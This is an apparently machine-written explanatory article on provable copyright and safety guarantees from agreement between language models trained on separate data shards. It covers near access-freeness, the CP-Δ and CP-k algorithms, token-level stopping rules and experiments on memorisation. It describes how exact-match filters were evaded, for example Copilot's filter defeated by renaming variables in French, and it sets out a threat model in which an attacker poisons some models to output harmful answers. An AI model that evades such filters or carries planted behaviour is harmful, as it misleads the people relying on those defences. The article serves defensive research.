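# Provable guarantees for language model outputs from agreement between independently trained models

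## Model probabilities, memorised text and the idea of agreement

A large language model can reproduce long passages of a copyrighted book from its training data, and it can pick up harmful behaviour that someone planted there. One family of defences uses several models, trained separately so that a given book or batch of tampered examples can have reached only some of them. The system may output a piece of text only if all or most of the models assign it a high enough probability. Otherwise it abstains, which means it returns nothing.

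For such systems, one can prove a limit on how often a bad output gets through without having to describe what a bad output looks like. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed this kind of guarantee for copyright under the name near access-freeness. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extended the idea to harms that nobody can detect by inspecting the output. The mathematics behind both is short and starts from how a language model produces text.

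### How a model assigns a probability to a text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 1, a model that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities form its next-token distribution. To write an answer, the software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y₁, y₂, …, y_T to a prompt x is therefore a product:

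p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. For a 50-token passage to have a probability of at least one in a thousand, its token probabilities must have a geometric mean of at least about 0.87, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. No more than three of the 50 tokens can have a probability as low as 0.1. Token probabilities in ordinary prose are typically much lower than this requires, because most points in a sentence have several reasonable continuations.

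The formula applies to any text, including text the model did not write. A single pass over the text gives the probability of each token in turn, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. Commercial systems regularly score text this way to save money. In speculative decoding, which *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model scores them all at once before the system accepts or rejects them. Using one model to score another's output in a safety scheme is therefore routine, provided the operator has access to the probabilities.

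Many systems sample only from the k most probable tokens at each step, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, and this affects the figures below. A common choice is k = 40, in which case a text has a probability of exactly zero if any of its tokens ranks 41st or lower at its step.

### Memorised text and the failure of exact matching

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data, exactly or nearly. The model assigns a memorised passage a far higher probability than comparable text from outside the training set. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of the model's weights, from extraction, which happens only when the model outputs the passage. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, before they call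 it extraction, because shorter matches can easily be coincidence.

*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) shows that a filter that blocks exact matches with the training data still lets through near copies of memorised text. GitHub's code assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked suggestions sharing about 150 characters with public code. It stopped Copilot from completing a famous square-root routine from the video game Quake. When the researchers gave the variables French names in the prompt, Copilot completed the same routine with French names, and the filter found no match. The researchers then built a stricter filter, which checks every run of ten tokens as the model writes. The models still produced near copies, with small changes such as a spelling mistake or "&" in place of "and".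 Without any filter, the researchers found up to twice as many memorised passages when they counted near copies as well as exact ones, though they warn that their similarity threshold may both overcount and undercount.

Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, tested whether Pythia-6.9b, an open research model, ranked the correct token first at each of the last ten positions in 7,000 training passages. It got all ten right in 10.5% of passages. In another 18.7% it got only one or two wrong, and an exact-match test misses all of these. The paper also describes 89.5% of passages as partially memorised, but that figure includes passages with eight or nine wrong tokens out of ten, so it means little. Even the lower figures overstate memorisation, because ten tokens are often predictable without it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable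 Memorization From First Principles*, found that another open model, OLMo 2 32B, completed 7.54% of ten-token endings from Wikipedia text in its training data, compared with 1.84% from Wikipedia articles dated after its training cutoff. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary predictability.

The evidence from longer passages is stronger. Cooper and colleagues studied near-verbatim extraction using 50-token endings, adding up the probabilities of versions within five token edits of the original. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, a Llama 1 model produces the exact text with probability 0.1431, and either the exact text or a near copy with probability at least 0.716. OLMo 2 32B had memorised 1.42% of a sample of Wikipedia passages counting only exact copies, and 2.57% counting near copies too. Both rates were close to zero for passages from after the training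 cutoff, so predictability does not explain the gap. In some cases the exact text had probability zero and the near copies more than 0.85. The near copies often differed from the original by as little as a space after a dash.

A wider filter does not really solve the problem. With a vocabulary of 32,000, more than a trillion sequences differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two places, not counting insertions, deletions, translations and renamed variables. Someone has to decide which of these are copies, and a model can always produce a variant that the rule does not cover.

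### Overlap and total variation distance

Comparing models avoids the need for such a rule. Suppose a prompt ends "She poured the tea into a" and only four words can follow. Two models assign these probabilities:

| Next word | Model A | Model B | Smaller of the two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| mug | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| glass | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
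| bowl | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities, which is 0.75 here. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models with no possible output in common have an overlap of 0. For three or more models, the overlap is the sum of the smallest probability that any of them gives to each output. The total variation distance between two models is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is 0.25 here, and it always equals 1 minus their overlap. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outputs. In the table, that set contains only "bowl", which has probability 0.30 under one model and 0.05 under the other.

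*TVP* (Sharma, 2026) explains what overlap means in speculative decoding. The system draws a token from the small model and keeps it with probability min(1, large model's probability / small model's probability). The overall chance of keeping a token equals the overlap between the two models' distributions. If the system rejects the token, it draws a replacement so that the final text follows the large model's distribution exactly. The method is fast, but it doesn't protect against memorised text, because anything the large model has memorised comes out as often as it would from that model alone.

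The simplest form of agreement changes one step, so that the system returns nothing when it rejects a token. The system draws a word from model A and keeps it with probability min(1, B/A), where B/A is the word's probability under model B divided by its probability under model A. It then returns "cup" with probability 0.40, "mug" with 0.20, "glass" with 0.10 and "bowl" with 0.05, and abstains with probability 0.25. No word is more probable than it was under either model. The same procedure works on whole answers, using the product formula to calculate their probabilities.

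Agreement is harder to reach on long answers. If the two models made the choice in the table twice in a row, their overlap on the pair of words would fall to about 0.59. Kalai and colleagues warn that overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer.

### The event bound

An unsafe set U is any set of outputs that we want to avoid. The risk of a model or system is the probability that its output is in U. Let q be the system and r a reference model.

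*Claim.* If q(y) ≤ c × r(y) for every output y, then q(U) ≤ c × r(U) for every set U.

*Proof.* Add up the inequality over the outputs in U: q(U) = Σ q(y) ≤ Σ c × r(y) = c × r(U).

This is the event bound. If c is 8 and the reference model's risk is one in a billion, the system's risk is at most eight in a billion. Vyas and colleagues state the bound as a lemma and measure the factor in bits, where k bits allow a factor of 2ᵏ, so a factor of 8 is 3 bits. The proof doesn't require probabilities to sum to 1, so it also covers systems that sometimes abstain. The bound applies to only one answer to one prompt, however. Over a million answers, a risk of eight in a billion per answer can add up to as much as 0.8%.

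The keep-or-abstain rule above satisfies the condition with c = 1 relative to both model A and model B. Its risk is therefore no higher than the safer model's, even if nobody knows which model that is. Suppose model A has memorised the *Gatsby* passage and emits it or a near copy with probability 0.7, while model B, trained without the book, does so with probability one in a billion. The system then does so with probability at most one in a billion.

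The event bound requires the ratio between a system's probability and a reference model's to be bounded for every output. A small total variation distance would not be enough, because it limits only the difference between the two models' risks. A system at a distance of 0.01 from the reference model could have a risk of just over 1% where the reference model's risk is one in a billion.

A reference risk can be very small in practice. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues scored books published after the training cutoff of Llama 3.1 70B, leaving out quotations from older works. The most probable 50-token passage in each book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. At 10⁻²¹, someone who sent a thousand queries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of seeing the passage once. If the risk were 8 times higher, the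 wait would still be most of the age of the universe. These figures are for exact passages. The combined risk of all near copies would be higher, but it could be much higher and still be negligible.

The event bound holds for every set U, so the operator does not have to write the set down, recognise its members or even know that it exists. If a model trained without the Quake code would almost never produce that routine under any variable names, the bound also covers the French version. The same applies to a security hole that no reviewer could spot. Someone must still justify the claim that the reference model's risk is low, but this is often easier than identifying the set, because the argument can rest on what went into the training data.

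The assumption that the reference model is unlikely to produce the unwanted output can also be false. If the reference model's risk is 0.2, a factor of 8 gives a limit of 1.6, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1. Kalai and colleagues state that if all the models produce unsafe outputs for a prompt, their procedure will too. Vyas and colleagues discuss a prompt that asks the model to print a text and then supplies the whole text. Even a model trained without that text will copy it out, so the bound permits copying. They consider this acceptable because nobody blames a word processor for what its user pastes into it.

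### Why voting over finished answers gives no such bound

A more familiar way to use agreement is to collect several answers and return the most common one. Usually the answers come from sampling one model repeatedly, which is called self-consistency. The reasoning, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) explains, is that an uncertain model gives scattered answers, so agreement is a sign of correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a rise from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems for Google's PaLM model with 40 samples. The formula it gives counts only matching final answers and does not use the text leading up to them or the model's probabilities.

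Voting makes the most common answer more likely to be chosen, even when it is wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of three samples gives it about 65% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting did harm on 56.6% and 65.7% of 198 hard science problems for two families of small models. Voting across different models does not reliably help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 0.843 and the best single model scored 0.905, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

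Those results concern accuracy, but voting has a more basic problem for safety, which an example with five models shows. Suppose an attacker has tampered with two of them so that both return the same harmful answer, while the three honest models return three different harmless ones. The harmful answer wins with two votes, since each of the others gets only one. Each honest model might have given the harmful answer a probability of one in a billion, so the system's risk is not bounded by any reasonable multiple c of theirs.

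A stricter vote would fix this. If a system outputs an answer only when two models independently produce exactly the same text, the probability of each output is the product of the two models' probabilities. That product cannot exceed either probability, so the event bound holds with c = 1. Kalai and colleagues call such a coincidence a "jinx" and start from it. But two models almost never write the same long answer, so the system would abstain nearly every time. Comparing probabilities keeps the bound without requiring identical text. One model writes the answer, and the others only need to have been about as likely to write it.

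## Splitting the training data to prevent copying

The event bound is useful only with a reference model that is unlikely to produce the unwanted output. For one copyrighted book, a model trained without that book is enough. But a training set contains many protected works, and a system might copy any of them, so each work needs a suitable reference model. Vyas and colleagues showed that two models can cover all the works if each work appears in only one place in the training data.

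### Near access-freeness

The guarantee is modelled on US copyright law, under which a copyright holder alleging infringement must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. The law allows coincidental similarity. In Feist v. Rural (1991), the Supreme Court gave the example of two poets who compose identical poems without knowing of each other, and said that both poems are original. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare a model with one that had no access to the work. If the first model is barely more likely than the second to produce something similar to the work, access made little difference.

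The formal version starts with a function called safe, which assigns to each protected work C a model safe_C trained on data that does not include C.

A model p is k-near access-free (k-NAF) if, for every prompt x and every protected work C, the divergence of p(· | x) from safe_C(· | x) is at most k bits.

A divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and the choice of divergence matters a good deal. The limit may also vary from prompt to prompt, and is then written kₓ. The algorithms below give limits of this kind, because the limits depend on how well the models agree on each prompt.

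The most direct way to choose safe_C is to train a model on everything except C, but this takes a separate model for every protected work. A developer could also use a model trained on a small, carefully licensed collection, or one trained only on material older than C. The option the paper calls sharded-safe requires only two models. The developer divides the training set into two shards and trains a model on each, so whichever shard a work is in, the other shard's model was not trained on it.

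Whoever splits the data also has to decide what counts as one work. Vyas and colleagues mean a single painting or piece of text, not an artist's collected output, because copyright does not cover style. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, point out that this leaves open whether the work is a chapter of *Harry Potter*, a volume or the whole series.

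Near access-freeness resembles differential privacy, a standard from privacy research that limits how much any one training example can change the trained model, but it is less strict. It restricts only the model's outputs, so a model whose weights contained the entire training set could satisfy it. It also restricts only increases in probability. In an example from Vyas and colleagues, model 1 saw a certain image in training and produces it 1% of the time, while model 2 did not see it and produces it 0.01% of the time. For a second image the positions are reversed, and otherwise the models agree. A system whose probabilities had to stay within a fixed factor of both models' probabilities, above and below, would need a factor of at least 10, but a factor of about 1.01 is enough if only increases are restricted.

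*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still copy its training data word for word.

### Maximum and average log-ratios

Vyas and colleagues use two divergences, both based on the log-ratio log₂(p(y) / safe_C(y)), which measures in bits how much more likely the system is than the safe model to produce an output y. The maximum divergence is the largest log-ratio over all outputs that p can produce. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over outputs drawn from p.

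If the maximum divergence is at most k, the event bound applies with a factor of 2ᵏ to any unsafe set, including the set of all outputs a court would find substantially similar to C.

A limit on the average log-ratio, or KL divergence, is much weaker than a limit on the maximum. For example, a system could emit a memorised work 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the safe model, which would produce the work with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The log-ratio for the work is about 993 bits, but it counts for only 1% of the average, so the KL divergence is 9.9 bits. Limiting the maximum divergence to 9.9 bits would instead keep the probability of copying to at most about 2⁻⁹⁹⁰.

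To get an event bound from KL divergence, Vyas and colleagues add an assumption. Suppose that the log-ratio falls within a fraction ε of its average, except with probability δ. Then for any unsafe set U:

p(U) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) × safe_C(U) + δ

The proof divides U into outputs with a typical log-ratio and all the others. The typical outputs obey the event bound with (1+ε)k in place of k, and the others together have probability at most δ. In the example above, the log-ratio is either 993 bits or almost zero, and never close to its average. The assumption holds only with ε slightly above 1 and δ = 0.01, and the bound then allows copying 1% of the time, which is how often the system copies. The KL version therefore depends on evidence that δ is tiny, and rare copying would make δ large.

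*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) derives the general difference between the two divergences. Let S be a work's surprisal, which is −log₂ of its probability under the safe model. If k is at least S, neither divergence limits copying. If k is below S, the maximum divergence limits the probability of copying to 2^(k−S), while the KL divergence limits it only to about k/S. With k = 500 and S = 1,000, these limits are 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ and one half, respectively.

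### The CP-Δ algorithm

Vyas and colleagues' first algorithm is CP-Δ, where CP stands for copy protection and Δ for the chosen divergence. It has three steps:

1. Remove duplicates from the training data and divide what remains into two shards.
2. Train a model on each shard. Call the models q₁ and q₂.
3. Given a prompt x, return each output y with probability proportional to the smaller of q₁(y | x) and q₂(y | x).

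This is the version for the maximum divergence. The KL version uses the geometric mean √(q₁(y | x) × q₂(y | x)) in step 3. Here are both versions for the two models in the tea example:

| Next word | Model A | Model B | CP-Δ, smaller probability | CP-Δ, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.533 | 0.477 |
| mug | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.267 | 0.261 |
| glass | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.131 |
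| bowl | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.067 | 0.131 |

The keep-or-abstain rule returns each word with the smaller of its two probabilities. CP-Δ never abstains, so it divides these smaller probabilities by their sum, the overlap of 0.75. This makes some words more likely than they are under one of the models, and the guarantee has to allow for that.

*Claim.* When CP-Δ uses the maximum divergence, it is kₓ-NAF with kₓ ≤ −log₂(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between q₁(· | x) and q₂(· | x).

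*Proof.* Let Z be the overlap of q₁ and q₂. Then p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z, which is at most q₁(y)/Z and at most q₂(y)/Z. Every log-ratio is therefore at most log₂(1/Z), whichever of the two models is the safe one for the work in question. Since Z is the overlap, it equals 1 − TV. (To check this, sum |a − b| = a + b − 2 min(a, b) over all outputs, which gives 2 × TV = 2 − 2Z.)

In the table, the limit is a factor of 1/0.75 = 1.33, or 0.42 bits. "Cup" reaches this limit relative to model B, and "bowl" reaches it relative to model A. The limit grows slowly as the models overlap less. It is 1 bit when the overlap is a half and 10 bits when the overlap is one in a thousand. Even 10 bits, a factor of 1,000, hardly matters if the safe model's chance of copying a work is one in 10²⁰.

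No system that always answers can do better. If p(y) is at most c times q₁(y) and at most c times q₂(y) for every output y, then p(y) is at most c times the smaller of the two. Adding up over all outputs gives 1 ≤ c × Z, so c is at least 1/Z. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result that is weaker by a factor of two, and concludes that no near access-free model can be built on two safe models that are far apart.

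For the geometric mean, the corresponding limit on the KL divergence is −2 log₂ Z, where Z is now the sum of the geometric means. (Vyas and colleagues write this Z as 1 minus the squared Hellinger distance, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.) The factor of 2 appears because the proof replaces the larger of the two KL divergences with their sum, and Vyas and colleagues note that this factor is often avoidable. In the table, Z is 0.937 and the limit is 0.19 bits. This is lower than the 0.42 bits under the other rule, but "bowl" now has 2.6 times its probability under model A, compared with 1.33 times under the other rule.

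CP-Δ also stays close to the models it combines. With the smaller-probability rule, its total variation distance from either model is no greater than their distance from each other. Vyas and colleagues describe two models at a distance of 0.01 that differ only because each copies from its own shard 1% of the time. The combined model is within about 0.01 of both and almost never copies. But this compares CP-Δ with models trained on half the data, so it doesn't show that CP-Δ is as good as a single model trained on all of it.

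### Two models that each copy half the time

A more extreme example in the paper shows how combining the models works. The training set contains two protected texts, C₁ in the first shard and C₂ in the second. Model q₁ outputs C₁ with probability one half and otherwise draws from a distribution q, which represents everything the two models learned in common. Model q₂ does the same with C₂. The distribution q gives both texts probability zero.

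The smaller of the two probabilities is zero for C₁, because q₂ never emits it, and zero for C₂, because q₁ never does. For every other output, it is half the probability under q. Dividing by the sum of these smaller probabilities, one half, gives exactly q. The combined model therefore never copies, although each original model copies half the time. Averaging the two models would instead produce C₁ and C₂ a quarter of the time each.

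Every ordinary output now has twice its probability under either model, so the true divergence is 1 bit. The total variation distance is one half, and the formula also gives 1 bit. The KL formula gives 2 bits, twice the true value. (The paper attaches this slack to the maximum version, which appears to be a slip.)

*Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Barak, 2023) describes memorised texts as spikes in a model's distribution. The two models are trained on shards with no works in common, so their spikes occur at different texts. Taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities, or their geometric mean, flattens these spikes.

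The two rules flatten the spikes by very different amounts when the probabilities are not exactly zero. Suppose q gives C₁ a probability of 10⁻¹². The smaller-probability rule then emits C₁ with probability about 10⁻¹². The geometric mean of one half and 10⁻¹² is about 10⁻⁶, so the geometric-mean rule emits C₁ about once in a million answers, or about once a day for a service that gives a million answers a day. This is about a million times as often as under the smaller-probability rule, but the geometric-mean rule's KL divergence is still only about 1 bit.

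Both rules suppress anything that only one model learned, whether or not copyright protects it. They treat a fact that appears in a single document the same way as a memorised paragraph. Elkin-Koren and colleagues object because copyright law lets authors reuse facts and ideas freely, and also permits parody and short quotation. A model that never saw a song is unlikely to write a parody of it, so a near access-free system is unlikely to write one either.

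### Rejection sampling with CP-k

CP-Δ is hard to run on long answers as it stands, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. It also has no setting to adjust, and it cannot make use of a model trained on all the data. Vyas and colleagues designed a second algorithm, CP-k, to deal with these problems. It takes any model p, the safe models and a threshold k:

1. Draw an answer y from p.
2. Compute the probability of y under p and under each safe model.
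3. If p(y) is at most 2ᵏ times the probability under every safe model, return y. Otherwise go back to step 1.

In the example with two memorised texts, let p be a model trained on both shards that emits C₁ a quarter of the time, C₂ a quarter of the time, and otherwise draws from q. With k = 0, CP-k rejects both texts because each has probability zero under one of the safe models. It accepts everything else because p and the safe models give ordinary outputs equal probabilities. CP-k needs two draws on average, and its output follows q.

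Call the chance of accepting a draw ν. The algorithm is kₓ-NAF in the maximum divergence, with

kₓ ≤ k + log₂(1/ν).

In any round, the chance of drawing and accepting y is at most 2ᵏ times y's probability under each safe model. Restarting after every rejection divides this bound by ν, which adds log₂(1/ν) bits. A system that abstained after the first rejection would avoid the extra term, so its risk would be at most 2ᵏ times that of each safe model.

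With acceptance rate ν, CP-k also needs 1/ν drafts on average, and its total variation distance from p is at most 1 − ν. Lowering k reduces the first term of the bound but rejects more drafts, which increases the second term. The paper suggests the heuristic of setting k to the median of the log-ratio, so that half of all drafts pass. The second term is then only 1 bit, but the output may differ substantially from p.

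No choice of k can bring CP-k's limit below −log₂ of the safe models' overlap, because CP-k always answers in the end. Chen and colleagues saw this effect in a small next-word model trained on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, where most values of kₓ were above 1 even with the threshold set at 1. They suggest adding randomness when the model generates text, for example by raising the sampling temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over the tokens. In their tests, a suitably higher temperature lowered the estimated limit.

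CP-k treats answers just above and just below its threshold differently. Smooth-CP-k avoids this by accepting y with probability min(1, 2ᵏ × s(y) / p(y)), where s(y) is the smallest probability that any safe model gives to y. If p is q₁ and k is 0, this is the keep-or-abstain rule, except that it retries instead of abstaining. Its output distribution is then exactly that of CP-Δ, but the software never has to compute Z.

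The smooth version also has a better guarantee. Let d be the sum of p − s over the outputs where p exceeds s. Smooth-CP-k accepts at least a fraction 1 − d of its drafts for any k ≥ 0. For plain CP-k, the theorem requires k to be at least log₂(2/(1 − d)) and guarantees an acceptance rate of (1 − d)/(1 + d). If d is 0.5, the smooth version with k = 0 has a limit of 1 bit. The plain version needs k = 2 and may accept as few as a third of its drafts, so its limit is about 3.6 bits.

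For some pairs of models, no finite k is possible. If no output has a positive probability under both models, then anything a system returns is impossible under at least one of them, and the log-ratio there is infinite. CP-Δ would have to divide by zero, and CP-k would reject every draft and never stop. With language models, exact zeros come mainly from sampling only the most probable tokens. Very small overlaps cause a similar problem in practice. At an overlap of one in a billion, the limit is a tolerable 30 bits, but smooth-CP-k with k = 0 and p = q₁ needs a billion drafts per answer.

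### Works that appear more than once

With two shards, the argument fails for any work that appears in both, because neither model is then safe for it. To handle works that appear in up to m datapoints, Vyas and colleagues divide the data into m + 1 shards and train a model on each. A work's datapoints can fall into at most m shards, so at least one shard does not contain the work, and the model trained on that shard can serve as safe_C without anyone needing to know which shard it is.

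CP-Δ then takes the smallest of the m + 1 probabilities for each output, and kₓ is at most −log₂ Z, where Z is the overlap of all the models. The KL version takes the (m + 1)th root of the product of the probabilities for each output, and kₓ is at most −(m + 1) log₂ Z, where Z is now the sum of those roots over all outputs. CP-k stays the same except that it checks more safe models.

The method quickly becomes less practical as m grows. If a work appears nine times, the data must be split into ten shards, so each model trains on only a tenth of it, and an answer must be plausible under all ten models. The overlap of ten models can never be larger than that of any two of them. Finding all the copies of a work and putting them in the same shard is much more practical, since two shards are then enough. Without this step, m would be large for many well-known works, because text on the web is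 so heavily duplicated. Vyas and colleagues suggest clustering the data by content or by author to group the copies, and expect the clustering to be approximate in practice.

A datapoint can also contain a work's protected content without being a copy. Elkin-Koren and colleagues illustrate this with Andy Warhol's portraits of the singer Prince, which Warhol based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph could reproduce the photograph's original elements. Under the m + 1 argument, each portrait would count as another appearance of Goldsmith's work, but a search for duplicate files would miss them.

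### The image experiment

Vyas and colleagues ran two experiments as a proof of concept. The first used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. To represent protected works, they added many copies of two other images, which made up about 2% of the enlarged set. They deliberately left the duplicates in and put all the copies of each image in a single shard.

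The researchers trained three diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The model trained on all the data produced both planted images. The other two were each trained on one shard, and each produced only the planted image in that shard. To make the models more alike, they used the same random noise to train all three. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the noise doesn't depend on the training images.

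With k = 500, CP-k rejected 3.5% of the full model's samples, and none of the 2,000 images it returned was a copy. At the full model's copying rate, about 70 would have been copies. Zero copies in 2,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, so the sample alone does not show that copying is astronomically rare.

The log-ratios formed two separate groups. The researchers checked the images by eye and by measuring pixel differences, and found that every image in the higher group was a copy of a planted image and every image in the lower group was an ordinary one. A threshold of 500 therefore separated the copies from the ordinary images without error in this experiment, although memorised images are easy to detect when just two images make up 2% of the training set.

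### What a bound of 2⁵⁰⁰ can mean

The proven limit in the image experiment is k + log₂(1/0.965), or just over 500 bits, which the paper rounds up to 501. This allows the system to produce any given image up to 2⁵⁰¹ (about 10¹⁵¹) times as often as the safe model does. The limit therefore restricts only images that the safe model produces with probability below 2⁻⁵⁰¹.

The probability of an exact copy probably remains negligible under this bound. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the best image models of the time needed about 2.5 bits to encode each one. A good model that has not memorised a typical image therefore gives it a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. Multiplying this by 2⁵⁰¹ still gives less than 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰.

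Vyas and colleagues note that this estimate covers exact copies only. An image can infringe without matching the original in every colour value, so the event bound needs the combined probability of all the near copies. If each value may differ from the original by one step on a scale of 256, there are about 2⁴⁸⁶⁹ near copies. Even if each were as probable as the original, the limit would be around 2⁻²³¹⁰. If each value may differ by three steps, which few people would notice, there are about 2⁸⁶²⁴, and simple counting no longer shows that the safe model's risk is small. The risk may still be tiny, but estimating it would require another method.

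Such a large k was needed partly because the researchers could not compute the probability of a finished image. Many different sequences of noisy images lead to the same final one, so CP-k compared the probabilities of whole sequences. The event bound extends the limit to finished images if we take the set to be all the sequences that end in a given image. But differences between the models add up over the steps, which raises k. Language models do not have this problem, because the sequence of tokens is the output.

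A limit of 500 bits would be generous for text. Vijayavallabh measured how surprising 758 protected passages were to a model trained without them. The median surprisal of a 50-token stretch, given the true text before it, was about 231 bits, so a 500-bit limit would place no restriction on copying such a stretch. At the same rate per token, the limit would start to restrict copying at about 108 tokens, or roughly 80 words. More predictable passages would have to be longer before it had any effect.

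### The text experiment

In the second experiment, Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of language models on two separate parts of C4, a large collection of web text. One pair had 125 million parameters per model and the other 350 million, which is very small by current standards. They applied CP-Δ to each next-token distribution separately, so Z was a sum over the vocabulary and easy to compute.

| Average per token | 125M models | 350M models |
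|---|---|---|
| Loss, original models | 3.87 | 3.20 |
| Loss, CP-Δ with smaller probability | 3.78 | 3.16 |
| Loss, CP-Δ with geometric mean | 3.70 | 3.13 |
| kₓ, maximum divergence | 0.508 | 0.228 |
| kₓ, KL divergence | 0.166 | 0.058 |
| Entropy | 3.637 | 3.225 |

The loss is the average surprisal of the actual next token, so lower is better. Both versions of CP-Δ had a slightly lower loss than the models they combined, probably because combining two models evens out their separate errors. The comparison leaves out a single model trained on both parts of the data, which is what a developer would otherwise use.

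Entropy is the average surprisal of a token drawn from the model itself. For the maximum divergence, kₓ was about 14% of the entropy in the smaller models and 7% in the larger ones. From this, Vyas and colleagues draw the rough conclusion that the chance of copying a passage should fall exponentially with its length, because each additional token loosens the limit by much less than it reduces the passage's probability under the safe model.

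The argument assumes that kₓ stays close to its average at every point in the text, which the researchers say will not strictly hold. The assumption is least likely to hold where it matters most, in a passage that only one model has memorised. That model gives each next token a probability near 1 and the other does not, so kₓ is far above its average over ordinary text. The experiment recorded the losses and the limits but did not measure copying, and the researchers planted no texts for the models to memorise.

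In later work, Chen and colleagues repeated 600 training samples 40 times each, prompted the models with the first ten tokens of each sample, and compared the continuations with the originals. Token-level CP-Δ made the outputs clearly less similar to the memorised text.

A harsher test gave mixed results. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, trained pairs of 7-billion-parameter models for 50 passes over 3,000 examples each, so that the models memorised them thoroughly. They then applied the geometric-mean version of CP-Δ at each token and looked at the worst 5% of outputs. On short stories, the average exact match fell from over 1,100 characters to under 40. On abstracts of mathematics papers, it fell from around 1,400 or more to 342 for one shard and 163 for the other. On Python code, it fell to about 280, but a plagiarism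 detector scored the outputs 0.99 and 1.00 out of 1, almost the same as without protection.

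## Requiring agreement at every token

CP-k compares the models only after one of them has finished an answer, so a disagreement in the first sentence wastes a whole draft. A system can instead compare them at every token, but it then needs a rule for handling disagreements. Stopping at a disagreement preserves the full event bound, but long answers almost never finish. Answers do finish if the system continues, but the bound can then weaken with every token.

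### The stopping rule

Take two models, q₁ and q₂, trained on separate shards. Given a prompt and the text so far, the system works as follows:

1. Draw a token v from q₁'s next-token distribution.
2. Keep v with probability min(1, q₂(v)/q₁(v)). Otherwise abstain.
3. If v is the token that marks the end of the text, return the text. If not, append v and go back to step 1.

The chance of drawing v and keeping it is the smaller of q₁(v) and q₂(v).

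*Claim.* The system returns any finished text y with probability at most min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)).

*Proof.* Let mₜ be the smaller of the probabilities that q₁ and q₂ assign to the token yₜ, given the prompt and the tokens before it. To return y, the system must draw and keep every token, so its probability of returning y is m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T. Each mₜ is at most q₁'s probability for that token, so the product is at most q₁(y | x). The same argument works for q₂.

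The event bound therefore holds with c = 1 relative to both models, as it does for the keep-or-abstain rule on whole answers. The proof also covers unfinished text, so the system's output is no more likely to start with a given passage than either model's answer is.

The chance of finishing is the sum of m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T over all possible texts. If the models' overlap is Z at every token, the chance of finishing T tokens is Zᵀ. To have a 50% chance of finishing 100 tokens, the models need an overlap of about 0.993 at every token. For 500 tokens, they need about 0.9986.

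### Why whole answers overlap more than their tokens suggest

The overlap of two models on whole answers is at least as large as the stopping rule's chance of finishing, and usually larger. Both are sums over all possible answers. For each answer, the overlap multiplies each model's token probabilities and takes the smaller product, while the stopping rule takes the smaller probability at each token and multiplies those, which can never give a larger result.

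The tea example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that choice comes up twice, and the words are "bowl" and then "cup". Model A gives the pair a probability of 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, and model B gives it 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, so the pair adds the smaller value, 0.025, to the whole-answer overlap. The stopping rule returns the pair with probability 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, because it uses A's lower probability for the first word and B's lower probability for the second. Over all pairs, the overlap is 0.5875 and the chance of finishing is 0.75² = 0.5625.

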